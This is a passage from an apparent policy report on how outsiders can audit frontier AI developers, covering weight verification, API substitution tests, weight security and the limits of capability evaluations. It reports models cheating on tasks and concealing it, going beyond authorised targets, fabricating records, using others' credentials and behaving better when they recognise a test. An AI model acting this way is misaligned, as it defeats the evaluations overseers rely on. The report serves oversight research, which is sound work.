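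Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He wrote that Anthropic had "redacted a lot" and accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing exactly what was driving the speed-up would have revealed commercial secrets and shown other developers how to go faster, increasing the risk METR was worried about.

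That argument is plausible, and so is the suspicion that commercial secrecy mattered more. Readers can't tell which motive mattered more because both would lead to the same redactions. They can rely on METR's judgement more than on Anthropic's alone, but they still have to trust an institution. A second evaluator with the same data could check METR's conclusion without making anything public, just as the back-checkers in Gujarat checked auditors' readings.

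### Repairs after a review

Several outside reviews have led developers to make changes. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) credits two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, with helping the company strengthen its safeguards. The American team found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses a computer on a customer's behalf. The team first thought attackers couldn't exploit them, then found a way that worked about half the time. The review was voluntary, and it exposed an attack that OpenAI's own safeguards had not stopped. However, the account of the repairs comes from OpenAI, which has reason to describe the collaboration as a success.

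After the summer pilot, OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had fixed every weakness that affected the safeguards in use. The two organisations reported this but said they hadn't verified the fixes. The fixes may be adequate, but in ordinary certification an auditor would at least have to see the remedy for a major nonconformity before issuing a certificate. These reviews were more thorough than most certification audits in finding faults but less strict about confirming that they were fixed.

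None of these reviews is known to have stopped or delayed the release of a model. OpenAI decided not to release its next Astra model in October, but it said it did so because the new agent hadn't stayed within the scope of its tasks. Outside reviewers may influence such decisions without anyone reporting it, for example if a developer holds a model back because it expects a bad review. There is better public evidence that reviews led developers to repair software than that they changed developers' plans.

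OpenAI and METR have provisionally agreed on another assessment of the monitoring system. METR can check whether the repairs hold by repeating the attacks that worked in the summer. It would learn more by also trying new ones, because a company can fix every fault on a list without fixing their cause.

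## What an outsider can verify about model weights

METR and Apollo can test only the models that a developer gives them. Their findings help users only if the same model later answers users' questions. A developer may have reasons to run a different one, since a smaller copy costs less and engineers keep making changes. To check whether the model is the same, an outsider has to look at its weights, the billions of numbers learned in training that determine how it responds.

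A developer who promises to use only tested models may be making up to five separate claims:

- These are the weights that the evaluator tested.
- These weights are now answering users.
- The developer trained them in the way it says.
- The developer protects them from theft.
- Nobody is using another copy.

Establishing the identity of a weight file requires different evidence from showing that no other copy is in use. An evaluator could do the first today, but nobody can yet do the second.

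### Identifying the tested file

A cryptographic hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into 64 characters. The same file always gives the same code, and changing a single number in the file gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same code.

An evaluator could use a hash to commit the developer to a file:

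1. Before the tests, the evaluator computes the hash of the weights on the machine that will run them.
2. The evaluator publishes the hash with the date and the results. The hash gives away nothing useful about the weights.
3. Later, an auditor computes the hash of the file that the developer is about to release and compares the two.

If the hash codes of the tested weights and the deployed weights match, the files are identical, so the developer can't swap in other weights and claim that they passed the tests. Nothing technical prevents developers from agreeing to this check now.

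The procedure's reliability depends on who computes the hash and on whose devices. If the developer runs the tests and emails the evaluator a hash, the evaluator knows only that the developer computed it from some file. An evaluator who works on the developer's devices, as METR and Redwood did at OpenAI, has to trust the developer's software to compute the hash correctly.

A matching hash also verifies only the weights. A model's answers depend on other things, including the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the developer adds to each conversation. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer et al., 2025) mentions three incidents in 2025 in which the version of the chatbot Grok on the social network X ran with an altered system prompt. Grok's owner, xAI, blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update. A hash of the weights would not have revealed any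 of these changes.

### A compressed copy of the model

Developers often compress a model by rounding its weights, which makes it cheaper to run. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 70 gigabytes at 8 bits. Almost every number in the compressed file is slightly different, so its hash is unrelated to the original's.

The two models may still behave almost identically. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared several models with compressed copies. The 70-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3 scored 78.2% on a broad test of knowledge, and its 8-bit copy scored 77.8%. On school maths problems the scores were 88.4% and 87.5%. Classifiers trained to tell the text of original and compressed models apart did no better than guessing. Compression can do more damage to a small model, though. The 8-billion-weight version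 of Llama 3 fell from 20.4% to 15.2% on harder maths problems.

A hash mismatch is weak evidence about a model's behaviour, because the hash changes completely whether the developer rounds the weights or somebody retrains the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. An auditor who treats every mismatch as a violation will flag a lot of harmless engineering changes, while one who accepts the explanation that the model was only compressed could miss a serious change.

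If the compression program always produces the same output from the same input, the evaluator can run it on the tested file and also publish the hash of the result, so that the auditor can recognise the approved copy. The evaluator should still repeat some of the tests on that copy, because rounding the weights may affect safety in ways that a maths score doesn't show.

### Connecting the file to a running server

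A developer could show the auditor the right file and serve users from another. Remote attestation addresses this with a chip that signs a statement about the software and data it has loaded. It works roughly as follows:

1. The chip maker builds a secret signing key into each chip and vouches for the matching public key.
2. When the server starts in its protected mode, the chip hashes the software it loads. That software then hashes the weights.
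3. A user's computer sends the server a random number. The chip signs a statement containing the hashes, the random number and the key for the encrypted connection.
4. The user's computer checks the signature and compares the hashes with those that the evaluator published.

The random number stops the developer from replaying an old statement. Including the connection key stops the developer from showing one server's statement while a different server answers.

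The user also has to know what the software does, because a program could hash the tested weights and then generate answers with different ones. Cai and colleagues therefore think attestation requires open-source software. An auditor could also inspect a private program and publish its hash, but users would then have to trust the inspection.

Nvidia's recent AI chips support this kind of protection. Cai and colleagues ran a small Llama model on one and found that the protected mode reduced total output by about 3% when the server handled 64 requests at once, and by 15% when it handled one. The reduction could be quite different for a frontier model, which runs on many chips that constantly exchange data. Cai and colleagues regard adoption as the main obstacle, because the developer has to set up the hardware and offer the statements.

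Attestation replaces trust in the developer's honesty with trust in the chip maker and the chip's security. Each attestation covers only the server that produced it. If the developer attests the servers used by one customer, other customers learn nothing about theirs.

### Comparing answers from the outside

Outsiders can also test a service without the developer's help by comparing its answers with those of a reference model. Most such research is about companies that sell access to other developers' models through an API, which lets customers' software send prompts and receive answers.

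Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collected ten replies to each of 25 prompts from the reference model and the same number from the service. Their test compares pairs of replies to the same prompt and counts the positions at which they have the same token, a word or piece of a word. Suppose two reference replies agree at 12 of 50 positions on average, and so do two replies from the service, but a reference reply and a service reply agree at only 9. The difference between the sources is then

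12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6.

If both sources were the same model, this number would be close to zero. To see whether 6 could be due to chance, the tester shuffles the replies between the two groups many times and recalculates. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give 6 or more, the test flags the service.

With those sample sizes and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test detected changes such as compression 77.4% of the time in the median case. Gao and colleagues then ran a stricter version on 31 services offering Llama models in summer 2024 and flagged 11, for under $1 per audit. One of the three researchers co-founded Together AI, whose services all passed. The researchers disclose this in the paper and say the company did not see the results before publication.

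Different software or settings can also change the answers, so a flag doesn't prove that the company used another model. A company that does use another model can avoid detection by using it only occasionally. When Cai and colleagues used a compressed copy for 20% of replies, the test flagged the service about as often as it would have flagged an honest one.

*API-TAIL* (2026), a paper from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, addresses both problems. Its test measures how surprising each reply would be if the claimed model had written it. Legitimate differences in settings tend to shift all the replies together, so the test first adjusts for that shift and then looks for individual replies that still stand out. If a reply has a total surprise of 58, and the claimed model would average 40 with a standard deviation of 5, its score is (58 − 40) / 5 = 3.6. The test flags the service if too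 many replies score above 3.

With 200 requests, the test detected a 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of model and request type. It flagged each of 26 apparently honest services at most 6.9% of the time. But in one combination, where the substitute was an older release of the same model, it never detected the substitution, even with 400 requests. The substitutions were simulated by mixing replies from known sources, so a company trying to avoid detection might succeed more often.

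The paper reports that two older tests caught no 10% substitutions when set to tolerate the same range of honest settings. One was adapted from Gao and colleagues' test. The other, from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu and colleagues, 2025), needs only one reply per prompt, which makes an audit look more like ordinary use. That matters because a company can recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

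*API-TAIL* requires a copy of the claimed model's weights, which outsiders don't have for closed models such as GPT or Claude. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) instead compares models sold by unofficial resellers with the developers' official services. Of 24 model offerings from three resellers, 11 failed a fingerprint test, which matches replies to a library of known models. Two sold as GPT-5 looked more like GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

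In a check with known answers, the fingerprint test wrongly flagged 3% of honest services and missed 5% of substitutions. At the 3% rate, fewer than one of the 24 would be expected to fail by chance. The test from Gao and colleagues wrongly flagged about 5% of honest services and missed about 19% of substitutions. The check covered only three kinds of substitution, all modelled on what the researchers had found at the resellers, so the tests may miss more substitutions of other kinds.

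A reseller's model can pass a fingerprint test and still perform much worse than the original. The test matched all three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash to the right model, but they answered only about 37% of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84% for Google's own service. Either the test was wrong or something other than the weights made the answers worse.

These comparisons assume that the official service is genuine, which is what an auditor of a frontier developer needs to check. An evaluator inside the company could solve this by saving a large set of replies while testing the model. Outsiders could later compare the public service's replies with the saved ones, provided the developer doesn't know which prompts the outsiders will use.

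The method of Chauvin and colleagues is even cheaper because it compares a service only with its own past. Some services return the probabilities the model gave to possible next tokens. Chauvin and colleagues sent the letter "x" to 189 services every hour for over four months and looked for sudden shifts in these probabilities. They found 37 suspected changes, none of which the companies confirmed. In laboratory tests, the method often detected very small amounts of retraining. Monitoring one service would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices.

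Comparing the probabilities a model assigns to its possible outputs with those recorded during its evaluation could show that the model has changed, but not whether the change matters, because new hardware can also shift the probabilities. The test also depends on the company's cooperation. Only 23% of the services that Chauvin and colleagues could reach on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models, returned the probabilities. Anthropic's own service didn't offer them in March 2025, according to Cai and colleagues.

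### Proofs attached to answers

A zero-knowledge proof could show which weights produced an answer without revealing the weights or relying on a chip maker. The developer publishes a commitment, which fixes the weights as a hash does but also allows proofs about them. For each answer, the developer proves that the committed weights produce it from the user's prompt. Anyone can check the proof in seconds.

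A language model mostly adds up enormous numbers of products. The sumcheck protocol, a common building block of these proofs, reduces checking a sum of about a billion terms to 30 short rounds. In each round, the checker picks a random number and the developer must reply consistently. A developer who started with a false total will almost certainly contradict itself. In practice, a hash can supply the random numbers, so the checker doesn't have to take part in the rounds.

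Producing the proofs takes a lot of computation because the developer has to account for every intermediate value, using a kind of arithmetic that AI chips aren't built for. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) lists reported proving times. One system takes just over 13 minutes on a single data-centre chip to prove one pass over 2,048 tokens of text by a model with 13 billion weights. Another proves whole answers at up to 174 tokens a minute, but that figure is for GPT-2, which has only 124 million weights. At that speed, a 500-token answer takes almost three minutes.

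A company claims to prove the answers of a model with 31 billion weights, the largest listed, at 53 tokens a second. That would be a large improvement, but the claim comes from a blog post that nobody has peer-reviewed. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes a framework that can reportedly support DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights, about 50 times as many as the 13-billion-weight model.

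Faster proof methods give a weaker guarantee. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) compares a full proof for a model with 7 billion weights, which took 388 seconds, with its own method, which takes milliseconds. The faster method checks values along a path through the network instead of the whole computation. Its proof also reveals the weights on that path, which a developer with a closed model may not want to disclose.

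An auditor could reduce the computation needed by asking for proofs of only some answers, chosen at random after the developer has given them. If 10% of the answers came from a substitute model, 30 checks would very probably catch at least one, because the developer could not produce valid proofs for those answers. At 13 minutes each, 30 proofs would take one chip about six and a half hours. A model many times larger would need far more time.

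The systems that Xia and colleagues measured round the weights to whole numbers before committing to them, so the commitment covers a compressed copy. An evaluator would have to confirm that this copy came from the tested file. The live service would also have to use the same rounded arithmetic, or some answers that the provider computed honestly would fail verification.

### Proving how a developer trained the model

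A hash of the finished weights can't confirm a developer's claim that it excluded instructions for making biological weapons from the training data. An auditor with enough access could read the training records, question the engineers and rerun short stretches of training from saved copies of the model to check whether the results match. This would be good evidence, though a developer might leave some training out of the records. METR's terms at Anthropic exclude the model's architecture, which would probably rule out the reruns.

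A cryptographic proof of training would show that the weights came from running a stated procedure on a committed dataset. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that one earlier system took about 15 minutes to prove a single training step for VGG-11, an older image-recognition network. At that speed, proving a run of 100,000 steps would take almost three years.

The largest language-model demonstration in the list from Xia and colleagues again uses a model with 13 billion weights, and it covers only fine-tuning, in which a developer adjusts a finished model. The system trains a small add-on and leaves the other weights unchanged. Each step still takes two to four minutes to prove, about a thousand times as long as it takes to run. If the same ratio held for a full training run of three months, the proof would take about 250 years on the same chips, or three months on a thousand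 times as many.

A proof of training would show that the developer used the data it had committed to, but somebody would still have to check that the data contained no biological weapons instructions. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) adds that such proofs don't hide the training procedure, which developers often regard as a trade secret.

Liang and colleagues avoid most of the computation by having the developer prove how well a model predicts certain texts instead of how it was trained. The developer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the texts, so it cannot adjust the weights to suit them. For a model with 13 billion weights, they estimate from measurements of the main components that the proof would take 131 seconds for a text of 512 tokens. The proof could support a claim about what the model does, but it provides no evidence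 of how the developer trained it.

### Protection from theft

A thief who copies the weights can run the model without any of the developer's safeguards. The usual yardstick for protection comes from Nevo, Karpur and colleagues (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. They identified 38 ways to steal weights and defined five security levels by the attackers that a developer could probably stop:

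- SL1: amateurs.
- SL2: professional criminals looking for easy targets.
- SL3: organised cybercrime groups and insiders.
- SL4: routine operations by the most capable state agencies.
- SL5: operations that those agencies treat as a top priority.

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends this framework to the techniques behind a model, which an employee can give away in a short conversation, and defines five similar levels for protecting them. Separately, the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) sets out requirements for SL5, the highest level of the original scale. In an essay published by IFP, an American think tank, some of those behind the 2024 report propose a national effort to reach SL5, so they evidently don't think developers have reached it yet.

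An auditor can test many of the controls. Suppose a model takes up 2 terabytes and the developer limits outgoing data to 10 megabytes a second. Copying the whole file would take about 2.3 days, which gives the security team time to notice. The auditor can try to send out a dummy file to see whether the limit holds and how soon somebody raises the alarm. But if a thief first compresses the weights to a quarter of their size, copying them takes only about 14 hours. The limit also does not stop someone from walking out with a disk. According to *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' laptops.

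A SOC 2 Type II report can cover some of these controls, but no ordinary audit firm can reproduce an attack by a state agency whose methods are years ahead of public knowledge. An SL5 certificate would therefore depend on whether the developer met a list of requirements and on expert judgement that those requirements are sufficient. If that judgement were wrong, the developer could meet every requirement and still have its weights stolen, an example of means-ends decoupling.

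An auditor cannot verify that nobody has stolen the weights. Copying a file leaves the original in place with the same hash. Access records may show nothing unusual even after a theft, if the thief used a route the records don't cover or deleted the entries. The auditor can still report that the controls worked when tested and that they found no sign of theft.

### Copies that nobody has declared

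The claim that no other copy is in use covers the developer's own copies as well as stolen ones. A company might serve the tested model to the public while its researchers use a version without safeguards. Every attestation from the public servers would be correct but wouldn't reveal the second version, because attestation shows only what a particular computer is running.

An auditor would need a complete list of the computers powerful enough to run the model, and a reliable record of what each one was doing, to confirm that no undeclared copy was running. In the developer's own data centres, the auditor could compare chip purchases and electricity use with the declared work. This might reveal a large undeclared project, but probably not a few servers running one extra copy. The list would also omit the computers of anyone who had stolen the weights.

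Fingerprint tests can help detect an unauthorised copy of a model if somebody offers it to the public, since an investigator can then send it prompts. They do not help with a copy used only in private, and no current method can establish that no other copy exists.

### Methods and remaining trust

| Claim | Method | Access needed | Trust that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| These are the tested weights | Hash | The file, both at the test and at release | That the evaluator hashed the file that ran the tests |
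| They now answer users | Remote attestation | Signed statements from the servers, and software that someone can inspect | The chip maker, the security of the chip, and whoever inspected the software |
| They now answer users | Comparison of answers | The public service, plus reference weights or saved replies | That the reference is genuine and the company doesn't recognise the test |
| They now answer users | Zero-knowledge proof | A commitment and proofs from the developer | That the commitment matches the tested model; too costly so far for most large models |
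| The developer trained them as stated | Records, interviews and partial reruns | Training data, code, saved copies and staff | That the records are complete |
| The developer trained them as stated | Proof of training | Commitments to the data and weights, and a public procedure | That the data are what the developer says; not yet feasible for a full frontier run |
| They are protected from theft | Tests of security controls | Systems, access records and staff | That the controls also stop attackers whom the auditor can't imitate |
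| No other copy is in use | List of computers, with records of their work | All of the developer's data centres, and everyone else's | That the list is complete, which nobody can currently confirm |

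## What an outsider can verify about evaluations

Proof that users are getting the tested model is only as useful as the tests. Suppose a developer announces, "We tested the model, and it fell below the danger threshold." A danger threshold is a level of ability at which the developer has promised extra safeguards, for example the ability to give substantial help to somebody building a biological weapon. The announcement supports a conclusion about danger only if six conditions hold:

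- The testers used the right version of the model.
- The tasks were sound, so that a model with the dangerous ability would pass them.
- The testers tried hard enough to draw out what the model can do.
- They graded the results honestly and correctly.
- They reported all the runs.
- The model behaved as it would have outside a test.

If each condition had an independent 90% chance of holding, all six would hold about 53% of the time (0.9⁶). One failed condition doesn't always change the conclusion, since a model far below the threshold would probably stay below it even if a few tasks were faulty. For a model near the threshold, the failure of any one condition can change the conclusion.

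### What each kind of access allows

An outsider with only API access can use the model as a paying customer does. Internal access also lets an outsider examine some of the developer's records and code and talk to some of its staff, or inspect the model's inner workings.

| Condition | With API access | With internal access | What nobody can fully confirm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right version | Compare replies with saved ones | Hash the weights | That no undeclared version is in use |
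| Sound tasks | Check published tasks and answers, which doesn't even require the model | Check the developer's private tasks | That the tasks cover every route to the danger |
| Enough effort | Try other prompts and set-ups | Use a version without safeguards, or retrain it | That nobody will find a better method later |
| Honest grading | Grade one's own runs | Read the records of the developer's runs | That the graders recognised every trick |
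| All runs reported | Nothing | Compare the report with records of computer use | That those records are complete |
| Same behaviour outside tests | Measure whether the model recognises the test | Compare tests with real use, or alter the model's internal signals | That the model never behaves differently |

Outside evaluators can have more than API access to a model without having full access. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol through an API in June, but OpenAI also let METR read the model's raw reasoning and use a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual guardrails.

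### One model, scores from 17.5% to 99.9%

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. It doesn't test for danger, but it shows how much a score can depend on the harness, the software that connects a model to a test and controls what the model can remember.

*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reports results for two harnesses. In the standard one, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The other kept Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations, using features OpenAI had designed for the model. Astra's best score was 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the other. At the "low" reasoning setting, it scored 17.5% and 98.0% respectively.

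All of these scores are accurate. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models on equal terms and the other to see how well a model does with its developer's tools. The higher score matters more for a claim about danger, because an attacker will use the best set-up available. If the danger threshold were 80% on a similar test, an evaluator with only the standard harness would have declared Astra safe by 17 points.

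OpenAI had already noticed the problem with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers looked at the model's attempts because its score of 7.8% puzzled the company. They found that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history grew too long. Turning on the two settings that OpenAI uses in its own products raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

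OpenAI had a commercial reason to investigate a low score on a test of intelligence. A developer has much less reason to investigate a low score on a test of dangerous abilities, since a low score lets it release the model with fewer safeguards. An outsider should therefore ask who tried to raise the score on the dangerous-abilities test, and how.

Readers can also go wrong by comparing scores from different set-ups. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW, like many others, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. The figure comparable with Sol's 7.8% is 62.7%.

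### When the model cheats

METR measures a model's "50% time horizon", the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same harness. For example, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer to a task. METR calculated the result in three ways:

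| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Too long for these tasks to measure reliably |

METR usually counts cheating as failure. This understates the model's ability if it could have solved the task honestly but found cheating easier. Counting cheating as success overstates the model's ability unless it could also complete real work by cheating. When METR excluded the runs with cheating, it had no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

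METR published all three figures and considers none of them robust. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and didn't reach the level of self-improvement that OpenAI's safety framework calls Critical. It based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The judgement is sensible, but it depends on the developer's figures and an extrapolation because METR could not settle the question with its own measurement.

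A developer that published only "11.3 hours" would be telling the truth, but an outsider would have to read the records of the runs to learn that the figure could have been six times higher.

### Faulty tasks

SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can fix real faults in software. It has 500 tasks, which experienced engineers checked before release. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second check of the 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently. This check found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks. Some tests required details that were not in the task description. One required a function named "get_annotation", so a model failed if it wrote a working function under another name.

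If no model could pass those 82 tasks honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84%. The best models had reached 80.9%. OpenAI also found that some of the tasks were in the models' training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors had considered almost impossible, and in one case its reasoning included information memorized from the software's release notes.

OpenAI audited tasks that a model often failed, so it was likely to find tests that were too strict but would have missed most tests that were too lenient.

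OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew that advice too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. Scores on them had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model that solved every sound task and no broken one would score about 70%, so if the estimate is right, at least 10 points of the 80.3% came from broken tasks. Some tests passed incomplete fixes. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' stored history.

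In an evaluation for dangerous capabilities, tests that reject correct answers are a greater worry than tests that accept wrong ones, because they make a capable model look harmless. Suppose the threshold is 60 correct answers out of 100. If a model can solve 70 of the tasks but the tests reject 15 of its correct answers, it will score 55, and the developer will announce that it fell below the threshold.

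Outsiders can find such faults without access to the model if they can see the tasks and the scoring. But a developer can't safely publish a detailed test on building a biological weapon, so only a few vetted experts could check it.

### What a clean result can show

The result of some tests is a count of failures. OpenAI built one after the attack on Hugging Face to see whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in 0%.

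The difference is very large, but Astra's true failure rate may not be zero, just as 30 honest log entries don't prove that all the others are honest. For independent runs, the usual 95% upper bound is the failure rate p at which the chance of a clean result falls to 5%. With 300 runs, the calculation is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%.

A quick approximation is 3 divided by the number of runs:

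| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A model that does a million tasks a day and fails at 1% of them would fail 10,000 times a day. Testers would need about three million runs without a failure to support a claim of fewer than one failure in a million.

The 1% bound depends on the grader catching every failure and on the runs being independent. If the grader notices only half of the failures, the bound doubles to about 2%. If the 300 runs are ten scenarios repeated 30 times, and the model nearly always does the same thing in a given scenario, the testers have only about ten observations, and the bound rises to about 26% of scenarios.

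Unreported runs can do more damage. A model that fails 1% of the time has a 5% chance of getting through 300 runs without a failure. A developer that tests it in 20 batches of 300 has about a 63% chance of getting at least one clean batch, and could publish only that batch, which would look the same as an honest result.

The bound also applies only to conditions like those tested. If a model never attacks the wrong computer in tasks designed to elicit such attacks, that is weak evidence about whether it would delete a customer's files, and no evidence about how it behaves when it does not treat the situation as a test.

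### Models that recognise a test

AI models can often tell a test from real use, much as a factory manager knows when an auditor is visiting. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models records of conversations and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model scored highest among that company's models.

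Anyone with API access can repeat this measurement. But a model that can recognise a test when asked may not do so unprompted, and Li and colleagues had to assume that the models answered honestly. The result also depends on which model wrote the real conversations, because in one of their experiments every model judged those written by Claude Opus 4.5 the most natural.

Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence on whether it does conflicts. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two of Anthropic's models a task that tempted them to take a forbidden shortcut. Adding one line saying the task was part of a benchmark cut the cheating rate of the newer model, Fable 5.2, from 34% to 7%, but barely changed that of the older Fable 5.1 (57% to 53%). peralice did the work in a couple of days on a single task and calls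 it very tentative. Fable 5.2 still cheated on an ordinary programming task with a flawed scoring system, which suggests that its good behaviour depended partly on spotting the trap.

Test recognition can also make a model look worse than it is. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study in which Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen measured how often six models respected warnings, both in a test and in similar real programming work. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. Many had misjudged the test's purpose. Models that guessed it correctly respected the warnings 61.3% of the time, compared with 22.8% for those that thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions and so presumably took the warning for a trick. Hsu and Arnesen caution that the tests and real cases matched only approximately.

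Other researchers have found smaller effects or none. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that models very rarely mentioned being tested in its experiments. This is only weak evidence that they didn't notice the tests, because a model may notice a test without writing that down, as Anthropic reports its Mythos 5 model does.

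Evaluators have several partial ways to allow for models recognising that they are being tested. They can look for remarks about being tested in a model's reasoning, but a model may recognise a test without saying so. They can build tests from real conversations, but OpenAI found that models notice small inconsistencies in the simulated tools. With access to a model's internals, they can weaken the signals associated with recognising a test and see whether its behaviour changes. Hua and colleagues made this work on a model they had deliberately trained to behave differently in tests, so their result doesn't show that it would work on a model that had learned to do so by itself.

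OpenAI also uses other AI agents to search for misbehaviour. These agents have found models that fabricated records and used other people's credentials. But RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026) notes that such searches can't show how often the misbehaviour occurs in real use.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside organisation declined to assess whether a frontier model was misaligned because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable. A certifier paid for each certificate it issued would have found it harder to decline.

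### Re-running, secret tasks and registration

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members develop the most advanced models. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) recommends re-running a developer's tests, especially when the result is surprising or close to a threshold. Repeating a test with the same model, prompts and scoring can expose mistakes in the first run, and changing the wording slightly can show whether the result depends on it. But if the tasks are faulty or the model recognises them, a second run will reproduce the misleading score.

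Chance also limits what a re-run can prove. Suppose the threshold is 50 correct answers out of 100, the developer reports 45, and an outsider repeats the test and gets 52. If the model's true rate is about 50%, chance alone will often move a score by five points or more, so the gap is not evidence of dishonesty, but it does show that 100 tasks were too few to tell which side of the threshold the model was on.

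Secret tasks address a different weakness. A developer that has never seen the tasks can't have trained its model on them, so a high score is better evidence of real ability than one on SWE-bench Verified. ARC Prize tested Astra on a set that it calls semi-private. Tasks become less secret with use, however, because an evaluator who uses the developer's API sends every task to the developer's servers. Secrecy also makes faulty tasks harder to find, since fewer people can check them.

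Advance registration would mean filing the test plan with an independent body before the test, as medical researchers do for clinical trials. The plan would name the model version, the tasks, the harness, the number of runs, the treatment of cheating and the threshold. Readers could then see that nobody had chosen between the 11.3-hour and 270-hour figures after learning which was more convenient. The registered plan could still be a bad one, and a developer could rehearse in private and register only once it knew that the model would pass. An auditor would need internal records to rule this out.

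### How the industry and the evaluators describe the work

The Frontier Model Forum gives outside assessors three jobs: confirming the developer's own tests, trying different methods, and adding expertise the developer lacks. It acknowledges that standards don't yet exist, that qualified experts are scarce, and that documents show more about how a safeguard should work than how it works in practice. But it leaves the decisions to developers, who engage assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals".

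Evaluators describe having little time to test models. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test Astra's biological abilities before release. SecureBio narrowed its assessment and ended up getting only four. AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions that several evaluators have adopted, states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluator, told NPR that testers often get only 10 to 14 days' notice. The main effect of having less time is that evaluators do less to draw out a model's abilities, so a low score on a dangerous task is less reassuring.

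The evaluators also doubt how well their results apply outside the test. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said it is very difficult to learn much from a test about how a model behaves in other settings. He doesn't think the tests are useless, and said there is now fairly strong evidence that current models are not gaming their tasks for some long-term goal.

The sharpest disagreement is about how much access assessors should have. The Forum wants them to receive "only the minimum information necessary", to protect training data and weights. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol explains why that may be too little. OpenAI had noticed and disclosed the model's fairly open cheating and concealment, which reassured METR because worse tendencies would probably have come to light too. METR might worry more about a later model that showed much less of this behavior, since training could have taught the model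 to hide it. METR considers it impossible to rule that out with ordinary testing before release, because an evaluator would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

METR tested Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve METR's report. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

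## What the evidence implies for a joint standard among AI developers

OpenAI could keep that right because each developer negotiates separately with each evaluator. If one evaluator's terms are too demanding, the developer can invite another or none at all. A joint standard could set minimum terms for everyone in advance.

### The planned standards authority

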